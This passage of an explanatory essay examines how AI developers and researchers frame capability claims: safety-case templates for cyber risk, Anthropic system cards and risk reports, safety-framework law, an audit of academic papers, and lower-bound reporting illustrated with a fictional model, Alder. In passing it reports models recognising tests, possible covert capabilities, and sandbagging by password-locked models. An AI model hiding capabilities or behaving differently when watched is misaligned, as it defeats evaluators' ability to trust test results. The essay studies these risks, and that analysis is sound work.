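*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an argument might run for cyberattacks. It breaks down the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into particular dangers. One is that someone with technical skills but no security training might use the system to attack critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks for this danger are *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The system counts as safe if its help doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

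Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks first, because a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This rule is reasonable for people, who tend to learn skills in order, but AI systems' strengths are less regular. Nobody can write tests for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so for those their template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan to take the system offline. That plan won't work if the developer has published the weights.

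The template also lists ways each step could fail. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its system happens to do badly. A government agency may fine-tune the model on private collections of security flaws and get more out of it than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds to allow for such surprises.

The paper treats each claim in its argument as simply true or false, but suggests that future versions attach probabilities. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the six claims and the claims are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If they aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

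Nobody has counted which step fails most often. Failures of elicitation are the best documented. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% with a new harness. We know less about how often proxy tasks mislead, because testers can't ethically carry out the real attack for comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are, then checking that proxy scores predict scores on similar tasks before applying the results to less similar ones. Its example of good enough prediction is an R² above 0.25. At 0.25, the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other scores, which would be a weak basis for a decision about weapons.

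Inability arguments will also become harder to make. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers have mainly relied on them so far. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that once systems cross dangerous thresholds, developers will instead have to argue that nobody can use the dangerous abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

### How Anthropic words its claims

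Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each major model, describing its tests and the company's judgement of the risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judges that the model falls short of a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model would meet if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty," the company adds, and it kept the same biological safeguards as in the previous version.

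Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 supported a similar judgement, mainly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological and chemical tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. On cybersecurity, the company writes, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This is more careful than "it cannot", but its strength depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for such capabilities.

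Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The concern about recognising tests became more pressing in November. According to Help Net Security, the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

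*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the biological results from the November system card. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agrees that the model is below CB-2 but wants to know what score would have put it above. Unless that score is stated in advance, outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below the threshold.

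Their sharper disagreement is about AI research. As evidence, the Opus 5.5 card says that Anthropic's measurements don't show AI doubling the pace of its development. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. The blogger argues that Anthropic therefore can't be confident that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for AI research. METR's central estimate is just under a doubling and its upper end is well above one, so the estimate alone doesn't justify confidence either way. The estimate was also for a different internal model, though the blogger considers the two reasonably close in ability. There would have been less to dispute if the claim had named the model and given an interval.

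### What the law asks for

Thresholds such as CB-2 come from companies' own safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how two jurisdictions have tied these frameworks to the law. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

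Such laws are only as precise as the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from established industries such as aviation, so low scores from a young industry are unsurprising. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words like "severe" without specifying anything to measure. If a company promises to act on "severe" risk in those terms, a regulator will struggle to show that the company broke its promise.

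The law also doesn't account well for harnesses. Riegler and colleagues point out that under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than about a third as much compute as the model's original training. Building a harness uses no training compute, even though it may change what the system can do far more than extra training would. They argue that whoever builds the harness should have a duty to assess the resulting system.

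### The audit of academic claims

Academic papers tend to give even less detail. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first posted May 2026, revised September 2026) searched a database of research papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 matching records. Of these, 18,574 tested a named language model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding.

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

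The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and when they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper was behind in all of these estimates, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

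An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. Few papers gave enough detail for a reader to correct this.

| Information | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Date of the test, in the full text | 18.4% |
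| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| Every relevant setting, in the full text | 1.2% |

The figures on reasoning and tools cover only papers whose models had those features. A language model extracted all this information, and two people checked a sample.

Gringras and Salahshoor also found that papers reporting failures used models about as far behind the frontier as papers reporting successes, although they had expected the models in negative papers to be further behind. The audit therefore doesn't show that the negative findings were due to old models, and nobody reran the tests with newer ones. But the audit does show that a doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" often can't tell which system failed or when.

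The two authors propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. This would be an easy improvement, but the three items leave out most of what a claim about an upper limit needs to specify, including the budget, the number of attempts and the users.

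### Publishing capability as a lower bound

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish their test results as lower bounds and state the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the developer did and didn't try. Developers that retain control of a model should keep monitoring how people use it. Those that publish the weights should do elicitation testing first, because they will have no control afterwards.

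The fictional company could publish such a bound by stating that Alder, with six weeks of specialist help and no code tool, locates at least some memory flaws, naming the right function in 12% of the test programs. A hospital that runs old software would learn more from this than from the claim that Alder "cannot find security flaws".

A lower bound doesn't show how much more the system can do, and Riegler and colleagues accept that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access to models. A developer that wants to justify releasing a system by something it can't do therefore also has to publish an upper bound for particular users. Describing the elicitation helps with both bounds, because readers can use the description to judge how far others might surpass the result.

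### Whether such a claim can guide a decision

A claim with eight parts and a list of exceptions is useful to a manager who has to approve a release, because the decision is just as specific. Alder's company has to decide whether to offer this version, without a code tool, to the public through its website, and the claim covers exactly that. The company can also use the exceptions to see when it needs to test again. If engineers plan to add a code tool in September, the company knows in June that it will need a new evaluation.

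The company can also keep safeguards in place in case its judgment is wrong. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still kept the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1. This choice is easier when the claim includes the uncertainty, because saying that a model "cannot" do something suggests that safeguards would be pointless.

A more serious problem is the work needed to renew the claim. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and if every change voids the old result, testers may never catch up. Comparing each new model only with the last one takes less work, but modest improvements can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking worrying. The blogger says of the biological results that "the frog continues to boil". Developers can reduce this risk by also comparing each model with a fixed earlier one, and by repeating the full evaluation once the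 total change exceeds an agreed amount.

### Whether "it might emulate anything" makes safety claims unfalsifiable

No number of failed tests can refute the universality argument, because it has no specified prompt, budget or user. The claim about Alder includes a budget and a group of users, so a test can refute it. Another team could try 300 more programs from the collection with the same version and settings. If the true success rate were 1%, they would expect about three crashes and would see ten or more only about once in 900 such tests, so ten crashes would be strong evidence that the company was wrong. A security researcher could also refute the company's forecast for its customers by showing that untrained people regularly succeed within five attempts.

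Sandbagging is another possible explanation for Alder's failures, though the fine-tuning results make it less likely. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered the password-locked models' hidden skills, but when Alder's specialists fine-tuned it on worked examples, they still got no crashes.

Someone who still believes that a prompt could make Alder an expert at finding flaws can write the prompt and run it. If it works within 5 million tokens, the company has to withdraw its claim as it applies to anyone who might get that prompt. If the person argues only that such a prompt must exist, the company can agree, because that is consistent with its claim.
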